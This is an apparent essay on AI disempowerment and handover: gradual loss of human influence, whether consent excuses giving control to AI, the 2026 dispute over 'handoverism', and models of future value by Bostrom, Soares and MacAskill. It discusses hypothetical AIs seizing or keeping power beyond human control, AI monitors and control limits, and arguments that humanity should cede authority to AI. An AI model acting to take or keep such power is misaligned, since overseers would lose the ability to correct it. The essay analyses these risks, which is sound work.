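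When one of these institutions fails people, they can usually push back through another. Badly paid workers can vote for a different government, and citizens whom the government ignores can go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these defences will weaken together, with each loss speeding up the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence the law, new laws can let AI into more jobs, and a culture that AIs largely produce can make the arrangement seem natural. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they may have nothing left to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the loss could be effectively irreversible, and they count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

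Gradual disempowerment can happen even when every AI does exactly what its user asked. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats it as the baseline scenario even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long.

People could ask obedient AIs how to keep their power, but the advice would be enough only where one person can act on it alone. An AI that serves a company well may correctly tell its owners that they will go bankrupt unless they get rid of their slow human managers. To keep those managers, the owners would need an agreement with their competitors. AI advice would make the agreement easier to draft, but the competitors could still refuse to sign it.

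The argument also depends on timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, finds that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans lose influence. If mass unemployment led to riots or a ban on the hammer robots, progress might stall while people could still stall it. Kulveit and colleagues' case is strongest if the harm stays mild until late, perhaps because most people are getting richer.

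### What consent can and cannot excuse

"Disempowerment" can mean several things, and consent makes more difference to some of them than to others. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power over someone, where power means being able to get them to do what they otherwise would not.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to make a good life for themselves, for example by finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that matter to them.
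- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A single human dictator would be enough to prevent it, because some human would still be shaping events.

Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has considerable power over the players but does not dominate them, because they have agreed to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. AIs that govern by consent might be like the coach. But consent cannot prevent disenfranchisement, which concerns only who shapes civilisation, and a humanity that has happily retired no longer does. People who call every handover a failure therefore object mainly to disenfranchisement, while people who think consent settles the matter object mainly to domination.

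Some philosophers hold that anyone able to control others dominates them, even without using that ability. By that standard, kind AIs with unchecked power might dominate people without ever giving an order. Bales grants that this could easily happen if AIs became powerful enough, and focuses on whether they would use that power.

Bales writes about AIs that seize power and do not care whether humans flourish, so the terms apply to a willing handover only by extension. Bales also concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AIs, which are speculative. Kulveit and colleagues need to assume less about any single AI, but more about how thoroughly AIs replace people.

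### The argument over handover in late 2026

By autumn 2026, this had become a public dispute about *handoverism*. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines it as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the future of the species.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, attacked a related attitude in a Harvard lecture in October, the consensus that humans will inevitably lose their leading role in the world. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website the next month, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), marked as Ball's own opinion. He says many people who expect humans to lose that role do not want it to happen, but find it hard to imagine an alternative that would survive the arrival of superintelligence. His example is a company whose AIs do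 almost everything better than people can, even people who use AI themselves. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a powerful reason to stop managing.

Ball admits that nobody has ever controlled the world from the top down, but argues that humans are still collectively its main actors, since no other species seriously competes with them for resources. He sees no reason why cleverer machines should end humans' claim to that position, since a citizen does not lose the right to choose a path in life because a neighbour has better judgement. He also argues that humans have a claim because they built the civilisation that AIs would inherit. The argument about citizens is more persuasive because it explains why a person may refuse even good advice, whereas having built something does not obviously give anyone a permanent right to run it.

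As evidence that displacement is not inevitable, Ball told his audience that if people five or ten years ago had known what today's AIs can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That counts against forecasts of faster displacement, but it is weaker evidence about Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which the trouble comes when companies no longer gain anything by keeping people involved. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball also conceded that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

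OpenAI takes a position that Carlsmith's definitions do not require. In a statement on superintelligence, it writes that it would rather never build it than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. OpenAI warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. It therefore proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, and making the first threshold depend on whether people can monitor the models.

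These limits address the danger of an AI that nobody can understand. They do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could happen with AIs that people understand fairly well, as long as those AIs are cheaper than human workers. Limiting how intelligent AIs may be does not limit how many jobs or government offices they may fill.

The dispute reached Anthropic on November 25. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some of the company's employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also listed remarks by Dario Amodei, the chief executive. In a 2024 essay, for example, Amodei described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to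 reward in humans. He has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit reproduced. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. He wrote that people have defended autocracy for millennia by saying it makes better or faster decisions. Even if that were true, he argued, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange for such decisions. He thinks this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. His post defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not mention the economy in which AIs hand out the rewards.

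Williams does not believe the denial, and finds support for handover in Amodei's writing and, more explicitly, in statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, as far as he knew them. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Jan Leike has disavowed the silent consensus.

Mowshowitz thinks these disavowals do not address the real problem. He thinks every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or would soon collapse, and that AI companies have no better plan than to improve their methods gradually and hope. Every way to avoid a handover seems to him at least as doomed, except not building superintelligence.

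The closest thing to a plan in Mowshowitz's survey comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to keep control with the help of AI monitors. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz says that even this needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, more modestly proposes that governments quickly get a much clearer view through reports on how much of their AI development work the companies have automated.

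Mowshowitz cannot find a stable arrangement, but he has not shown that one is impossible. Still, Ball, who hates the silent consensus, also says it is difficult to describe how humans would stay in control alongside far more intelligent machines. OpenAI comes close to accepting Mowshowitz's remaining option by stating that it would rather give up superintelligence than human control, but it still relies on its competitors to make the same promise.

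### The case for handing over

Defenders of handover mostly argue from results. According to Mills, they think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters and keep people from harm better than any human, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They argue, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all. Amodei has made a similar point about decisions that lives depend on.

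Others accept handover because they think the alternatives are worse. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects humanity to end up permanently under a hopefully benevolent AI. He would not choose this outcome, but he sees no other once superintelligence exists, and he most fears that everyone might die. His position is closer to resignation than enthusiasm, and it depends on his belief that people can no longer stop superintelligence.

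Carlsmith thinks AIs may well be *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, which would be a different reason to give up some control. People might then give AIs protections, property and a part in politics because the AIs deserved them. Keeping such beings under complete control could be a serious wrong, and Carlsmith worries that his own work on alignment could contribute to it. This argument supports sharing power with AIs more clearly than giving up human power altogether, because people can give others the vote and keep their own. They might lose their influence, though, if AIs came to heavily outnumber them.

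Carlsmith pictures an outcome in which people still try to understand and shape their situation, with AIs as friendly, honest and wise assistants. He does not urge an early handover of control, but he expects people to be tempted to leave more and more to AIs. AIs may soon make choices that people struggle to follow, and may predict what people would really want better than the people themselves can.

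Support for handover is hard to measure. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it, and that the view is even more common inside AI companies, while the general public strongly dislikes the idea. The 30–40% figure is one observer's guess, and people who think handover is inevitable could easily be mistaken for supporters.

### Giving away a task and giving away government

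The comparison with self-driving cars supports handing control to AI less than its defenders want, because passengers in a driverless taxi give up the steering but still choose the destination and can get out. Ball uses the same image to argue against handover, saying that people would be passengers in a very nice car with no control over where it was going.

Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on having it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that the AI industry finds it increasingly hard to separate governing from doing such tasks. One can still distinguish them by asking who decides what the work is for, and whether that person can notice when it goes wrong and change it. By this standard, an AI that designs a drug at a hospital's request is doing a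 task, while one that decides which diseases deserve money, with no possibility of appeal, is governing, whatever its official title.

How much work AI does is therefore a poor measure of how much power people have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they might still not be disempowered in any important sense. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that each version speeds up work on the next. People at the company can still decide what to build. Amodei says he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, but he has not said at what point supervision stops being meaningful.

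Kulveit and colleagues' argument shows how the line between delegating tasks and handing over government can fail even if everyone respects it. Officials can delegate the drafting of budgets, then the forecasts behind them, then the monitoring of results, until they no longer know enough to reject what the AIs propose. Each step delegates only a task, but together the steps amount to government by AI, without any parliament having voted for it.

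### What would make consent real

Carlsmith counts a transfer of power as voluntary if nobody manipulated or coerced the people who made it. That rules out the worst cases, but people can still agree freely without knowing what they are agreeing to. Someone who agrees to let AIs run the courts should know how reliable the AIs are, how they decide cases and what it would take to remove them. At present even governments cannot easily tell how far AI companies have automated their own work, so Apollo Research wants reports on it.

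It is hard to check whether an AI adviser is manipulating someone when it is cleverer than they are. AIs might also change what people want, so that they genuinely prefer to be governed. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. Even without manipulation, people tend to trust machines too much. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road. Having to decide quickly makes this worse. An official who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than half a minute for each, so their signature is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

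Competition raises a harder problem because it can produce an outcome nobody wanted, even though everyone acted freely. Imagine two companies whose owners would rather keep human managers. Counting both profit and the control the owners value, each company is worth 10 to its owners if both keep their managers. If only one replaces its managers with AIs, it is worth 14 and its rival 4. If both do, each is worth 8. Each company does better by replacing its managers, whatever the other does, so both end up with 8 instead of 10. Nobody deceived the owners or threatened them with violence, yet it would be odd to say that together they had consented to the result. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon" and thinks AI developers are under this kind of pressure. In roon's view, whatever an organisation's original goal, it ends up giving more of itself to bringing about the machine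 future.

Consent also means more if people can withdraw it. To take power back from AIs, people need the legal right to do so, the knowledge to run things themselves, institutions that can work without the AIs, and some way to cope with the disruption of switching. Staying ready is expensive because it means training people for jobs that AIs do better, and competition would push companies and governments to stop paying for it. A reversible handover can therefore become permanent without any further decision.

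It is also unclear who could agree to a handover on everyone's behalf. A person who takes a driverless taxi accepts the risk mainly for one journey, but nobody can opt out of a change in who governs the world. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of already deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* applies the complaint to Anthropic, which once helped gather about 1,000 Americans to revise the document setting out how Claude should behave. They could change Claude's values but had no say in whether anyone should build it, and the company remained free to ignore them. The article argues that a legitimate process would begin with the decision about whether to build it.

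Amodei has suggested some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which would give any decision much better authority than a company could. He says both that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI and that people should never trade away self-determination, but these principles could conflict. If a majority voted for permanent rule by AI, protecting self-determination would mean overruling the vote.

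Making the handover reversible would partly resolve this. Voters constantly make decisions that affect children and people not yet born, and part of the justification is that those people can later vote to change those decisions. A permanent handover would lack that justification, because people born later could not undo it, and a century afterwards almost nobody who had agreed to it would be alive. A 20-year handover, with human institutions ready to take over again, would have a far better claim to consent and would be much closer to delegating a task.

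### Comfort under rogue AIs, and surrender to obedient ones

Bales's categories and the three views on consent apply as follows to future 2, where rogue AIs keep humans in comfort, and future 3, where people cannot take back the power they gave to obedient AIs:

| | Future 2 | Future 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domination | Yes, since nobody agreed to the AIs' power | Perhaps not at first, but arguably once people cannot withdraw |
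| Incapacitation | Not necessarily, if people can still make good lives for themselves | Depends on how much of their own lives people still run |
| Disenfranchisement | Yes | Yes, except for whatever people can still tell the AIs to do |
| Carlsmith's definition | Loss of control | No loss of control |
| The view that any end to human control is failure | Failure | Failure |
| The view that real consent excuses a handover | Failure | Depends on what people agreed to |

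All three views condemn future 2, and the comfort makes no difference, because they are judging who has power and how they got it. (Whether such rule might still be better than human rule is a separate question.)

In one version of Future 3, people debate the handover for years, understand that it is permanent, and approve it by a large majority. That is about as good as consent to an irreversible handover can get, though it leaves out the minority and everyone born later. In another version, people delegate one task after another, always meaning to keep the final say, and eventually discover that they have lost it. They agreed to each step but never to a permanent handover, so even if consent can excuse a handover, it does not excuse this one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of drift is a serious danger even if nobody ever proposes a handover.

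## Success as the share of possible value achieved

People could keep control of AI forever, or give it up with everyone's full consent, and still end up with a far worse future than they could have had. Some philosophers therefore judge an outcome by how much of the possible value it achieves. On this view, who holds power matters mainly because it affects what the future contains.

### Catastrophes in which nobody has to die

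The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a well-known classification in a 2013 paper on existential risk. It relies on the idea of *technological maturity*, the point at which people's productive capacity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of existential catastrophe:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
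- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins them.

Extinction is the only kind of catastrophe that has to involve anyone's death. A stagnant civilisation could be peaceful for millions of years and still count as a catastrophe because it achieved far less value than it could have.

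Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines existential catastrophe in the 2020 book *The Precipice* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That potential is roughly the range of futures still open to humanity, so people can destroy it by closing off the good ones. Besides extinction, Ord includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. A few people might force the dystopia on everyone else, or most people might want it because of a mistaken ideology. Competition might also produce a dystopia that nobody wants, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

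On both accounts, a permanent ban on superintelligence can be a catastrophe. Carlsmith classes it as a costly non-failure, since people keep control and lose the main benefits. But if people cannot reach technological maturity without superintelligence, the ban is permanent stagnation in Bostrom's terms, which puts it in the same broad category as extinction. If people can instead lift the ban after 50 years, nearly all of humanity's potential, in Ord's sense, remains.

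### Seven grades of future

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, then both at MIRI, used a scale with seven grades instead of just catastrophe or no catastrophe. The scale covers everything humanity could reach in space before the expansion of the universe or a well-defended alien civilisation stopped it. The percentages below are Soares's estimates, converted from odds, for a future in which humans never build superintelligence.

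| Grade | Definition | Humans never build superintelligence | The same, if aliens never overpower them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 3% | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans, who lead fuller lives with far less pointless misfortune | 15% | 68% |
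| Pretty good | Worse than a weak utopia, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than "pretty good" but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of a strong dystopia | 3% | 1% |
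| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0 |

Soares described these numbers as off-the-cuff guesses and expected some of them to prove inconsistent.

He also graded three other scenarios. In the first, humans solve every problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. A reader complained that this is close to the best outcome almost by definition. In the second, a random alien species arrives with its own aligned superintelligence and takes over, and he expects most such outcomes to be "pretty good" or "meh". In the third, humans build a misaligned superintelligence, which he expects to fill space with something worthless and unconscious. His intuition is that value falls by a large factor at each step from aligned superintelligence to unaided humans, to random aliens, to misaligned AI. He gives strong dystopia almost no chance in any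 of these scenarios.

He rates a future without superintelligence so low largely because he sees an 80% chance that aliens, or an AI they built, would eventually overpower a humanity that lacked it. He thinks humans left to themselves would have an 82% chance of a weak or strong utopia. The remaining 20% chance that humans stay in charge therefore contributes about 16 of the 18 percentage points for utopia in the middle column (0.2 × 82%). His evidence for aliens, which he calls weak to moderate, is that humans appeared fairly early in the history of the universe, as one would expect if intelligent life is common and the early arrivals take all the room. For someone who expects no aliens, the right-hand column applies, and a ban looks far less disastrous.

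Soares also thinks human minds, which can hold fewer than ten things at once, are too limited to make the best use of the stars. He guesses that giving up superintelligence for good would make the future orders of magnitude worse than it would be with a fully aligned one. This doesn't fit well with the right-hand column, where a 14% chance of getting at least 95% of all possible value is alone worth about 13% of the total, so the loss is less than a factor of eight. Still, the grades can hide large losses because a weak utopia has no minimum share. A future that realised a thousandth of its potential could in principle qualify.

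His other worry is that a civilisation without superintelligence might get stuck. He is fairly hopeful as long as dissatisfied groups can always leave and try a new way of living elsewhere in space. If they cannot, he thinks there is a big chance that people will fall into a bad arrangement and stay there. He still thinks it is sane to postpone superintelligence until people know how to align it, and that only renouncing it permanently would be a mistake.

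### Survival multiplied by flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), uses a simple model to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the futures that follow if people succeed:

value of the future = survival × flourishing

Survival is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if it does. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

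MacAskill's illustration, which is close to his own view, sets survival at 0.8 and flourishing at 0.1. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

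The ratio is very sensitive to the starting guesses. The top row of this table comes from *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a technical supplement from Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill's essay.

| Survival | Flourishing | Value now | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
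| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The supplement adds a reason why preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% of the best feasible and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average flourishing is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that they live in the badly run world is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%, so the future they saved is worth on average only about 1.9% of the best feasible. A higher risk of catastrophe could also go with a better future for those who avoid it. For example, if very little computing power turns out to be enough for great intelligence, AI takeover is more likely, but people who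 avoid it can also do more with what they have. Forethought thinks the first effect is stronger but calls this debatable.

Nobody can fully eliminate the risk of catastrophe or fully close the gap in flourishing, so the comparison also depends on how much progress people can make on each. In MacAskill's example, removing 1% of the risk of catastrophe does as much good as closing about 0.03% of the gap in flourishing. MacAskill considers the strongest objection to his view to be that people may not know how to close even that much. People already want to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of everyone in the country dying by a tenth of a percentage point. There is no comparable demand for making good use of distant galaxies. One company or foundation can stockpile protective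 equipment against a pandemic, but rights for digital minds would need laws and perhaps treaties. AI safety took many years to become a field, and if superintelligence comes as soon as Christiano fears, a new field devoted to flourishing may not have time to achieve anything.

Forethought replies that solvable problems rarely differ in difficulty by more than a factor of about 100, and that nobody has tried hard enough to solve this problem to know that it is intractable. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that any particular project would work. MacAskill therefore claims only that improving futures in which humanity survives is in the same range of priority as preventing catastrophe.

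### Why the best futures may be rare

The arithmetic depends on flourishing being low, which is surprising if one expects a rich, free and peaceful world to be nearly as good as possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call such a world *common-sense utopia*. In their version, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether this world would be a *mostly-great future*, with at least half the value of the best feasible future, or even a *eutopia*, with at least 90%.

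They doubt it, because a single mistake that few people notice could lose most of the possible value. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Future people may face harder questions. If they treat digital minds as property, they may wrong the great majority of all beings. If they give digital minds the vote, those minds may multiply until they outvote everyone else, and something distinctively human may disappear. No choice is safe on every reasonable view of morality. For example, filling space with machines that feel bliss and do nothing else would be excellent if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also needs friendship and knowledge.

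Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may behave like a product of several factors. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each gets a random score between 0 and 1. The product averages about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. The average future achieves about a fifteenth of the value of a future at the 99.9th percentile, which scores about 0.48.

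If value is instead the average of the five scores, the typical future scores 0.5 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.87, so the typical future achieves more than half of what is feasible. The debate over the fragility of value also depends on whether the components of value are multiplied or added. The examples of moral error show that some goods may work like factors in a product, but not that most do.

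### Whether value levels off

The value of common-sense utopia also depends on scale. On a *linear* theory of value, twice the resources, used equally well, do twice the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way would therefore achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, and common-sense utopia would achieve even less because it occupies a single solar system.

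To achieve most of the possible value, people would need resources and would also have to use them in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than almost all others, just as the most successful books sell far more copies than most. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about how well a civilisation could use a galaxy's resources, but it suggests that the best can be much better than the very good.

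Many people find the linear theory fanatical. It ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of common-sense utopia. One way to avoid this is to say that value is *bounded*, meaning that it approaches a ceiling and further additions count for less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this seldom makes a great future easy to reach:

- If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. A curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so the theory is linear in practice.
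- If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things have separate ceilings, small amounts of bad become very important. Suppose one star system of good is enough to get halfway to the upper limit. Then by symmetry one star system of bad gets halfway to the lower limit, and a civilisation spanning billions of galaxies could lose half its value to a single terrible star system.
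- If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and people subtract bad from good before applying it, a great future is fairly easy to reach. But a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness would cancel out, and adding one common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

They conclude that theories on which great futures are easy to reach are few and have serious problems. But every theory on the list has an implication that most people would reject, and the linear theory implies that we should stake everyone's life on a 0.001% chance. Someone could reasonably be more confident that common-sense utopia is a great success than in any general theory that implies otherwise.

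The choice of theory can reverse a practical decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction, and a bold plan with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia counts as 1, extinction as 0 and dystopia as −1, the bold plan scores 0.6. The cautious plan scores about 0.05 if common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, as it might be on a linear theory, but 0.77 if it is worth 0.8. To average the theories, people must first put them on a common scale. Depending on how they do this, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the cautious plan far ahead, slightly ahead or far behind.

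MacAskill points out that people can care about the share of value achieved without believing in objective moral facts, because they can measure the future by the values they would hold after careful reflection. They also don't have to think that good results justify any means. These replies widen the view's appeal, but they leave everyone with a different measure. One reader of Soares's essay was unsure whose idea of value the seven grades assumed, and was told to use their own.

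### Whether people would find the best future anyway

An outcome can be likely even if it is a tiny share of the possible outcomes. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for those arrangements. People with superintelligent advisers might similarly work out what is best and aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that most people probably would not. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them do not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same conclusions in enough detail. Even two people who only want to maximise happiness could disagree about which kinds of mind and experience to create.

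Wealth may not make people much more altruistic. Each year, billionaires give away around 6% of what they could spend without shrinking their fortunes. This is weak evidence of what people would do if they each owned a galaxy, but it doesn't suggest that people become mainly altruistic once they have all they need.

Trade between people with different values is more promising. If most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works badly between groups that each want as much as possible of different things, because one group can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. Threats could also ruin trade. Someone who does not care about animals could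 threaten to torture them to extract payment from someone who does. If only a few people hold power, it is also less likely that any of them has the right values and can bargain for them.

These arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's value, given survival, from less than 1% of what it could be to nearly 10%. He then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. If the probability of survival is 0.8, going from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio between the two gains from 396 to 36. A change that large after one round of argument is a good reason not to rely heavily on any particular ratio.

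### Viatopia

Even if success means coming close to the best possible future, working out what that future is and then building it may be a bad way to get there. People have tried this often, with terrible results. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* accepts that utopian thinking has a bad record, even leaving aside the atrocities committed in its name. Each generation's perfect society has tended to look dystopian to later ones, and there is no reason to expect today's designs to do better.

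The philosopher Karl Popper's alternative was "piecemeal engineering", fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. Forethought likes much about this approach but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. The approach cannot settle whether people should speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate society that is on course for a near-best future. More exactly, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. People can work towards viatopia without knowing what the best future would be. A viatopia would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, plenty of wealth and knowledge, and ways to avoid war. It would keep many futures open, help people reflect on their values, and let better arguments gain support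 over time.

The threshold and the description can classify the same society differently. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.54, so it meets the threshold, although hardly anyone would call it safe. A society certain to remain a common-sense utopia forever falls short of the threshold if value is linear. Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real society, so the description is a more useful guide than the threshold.

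Viatopia avoids much of the worry about ideals, because its supporters do not have to impose a vision on anyone. One reader objected that it still assumes a "we" that does not exist, since most people are unwilling or unable to have such a discussion and even the more thoughtful cannot agree. Moral trade weakens the objection a little, because people can trade without agreeing about what is good, but they must still agree on who owns what and how to stop threats. Another reader wondered whether a society should keep its options open for ever, in case the vision it settles on is a mistake it can't yet recognise.

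### A ban, a mathematician and a disappointing paradise

Future 4, in which a ban on superintelligence is permanent, could count as almost anything from failure to success. Suppose that under the ban people eventually build something like common-sense utopia around the Sun and never leave. If value is linear, this society achieves almost none of the value that was possible. In Forethought's formal model, any future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero counts as a failure to survive, so a hundred billion happy people would then count as an existential catastrophe. If value levels off early, the same society might achieve 80% of what was possible. The ban also need not confine people to one solar system. Soares thinks that ordinary humans could slowly settle the stars and do much of what a superintelligence would have done "the long way", if they stay free and nobody stronger interferes.

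In future 5, superintelligence is safe only for mathematics. Its theorems would have some value if knowledge is good for its own sake, and they would probably speed up physics and engineering. They would help much less with the questions on which Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to lose the most value, such as how to treat digital minds and what makes a life go well. Soares wants superintelligence in the long run partly for help with what the future should look like, and a system used only for mathematics cannot give that help. If people can still learn to use superintelligence safely for other things, they have lost little potential, and future 5 may even be a viatopia. If they never can, future 5 is probably only somewhat better than future 4.

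Future 7, in which people widely share safe superintelligent help but achieve only a small part of what was possible, is a victory by Carlsmith's rules. If it reaches 10% of the possible value and can never improve, then in MacAskill's model humanity has survived but lost the other 90%. This outcome also fits Bostrom's flawed realisation, if something this pleasant can count as "dismally" flawed. Ord's inescapable dystopia describes it poorly, because its inhabitants may be delighted with their lives. If they can still change course, however, the low share is only a prediction about what they will do, and the potential is not yet lost.

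A contribution to an online *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns against thinking of such futures as barren or hollow. Even a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could be far better than today's world, and all the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real. People in future 7 could therefore be right to celebrate their lives, even though they have missed nine tenths of the possible value.

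## Whether keeping control makes an outcome good

Carlsmith's test is whether rogue AIs hold power, while another test is how valuable the future is. The two agree as long as humans would use control well and rogue AIs would use it badly. They disagree when humans stay in charge and the result is terrible, or when humans lose control and the result is bearable.

### Control and alignment as separate problems

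Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI. Along the way they separate two problems that people often run together. The control problem is how to stay in charge of an intelligence superior to one's own, and the alignment problem is how to make an AI act as people intend. People could solve either problem without the other, so there are four possible outcomes:

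| | Aligned | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In control | Best: the AI promotes human flourishing, and people can control it | Third: the AI sometimes acts against human interests, but people can then correct it |
| Loss of control | Second: people cannot control the AI, but it improves human welfare | Worst: the AI acts deeply against human interests, and nobody can stop it |

Few people would dispute which cells are best and worst. The order of the other two is less obvious, and Druzin and colleagues say only that an aligned AI beyond human control is "arguably" better than a misaligned AI under human control. The aligned AI would take away much of humanity's agency but still do what people wanted, whereas the misaligned one would do some damage before anyone corrected it. Druzin and colleagues describe alignment as a failsafe because it protects people if they lose control.

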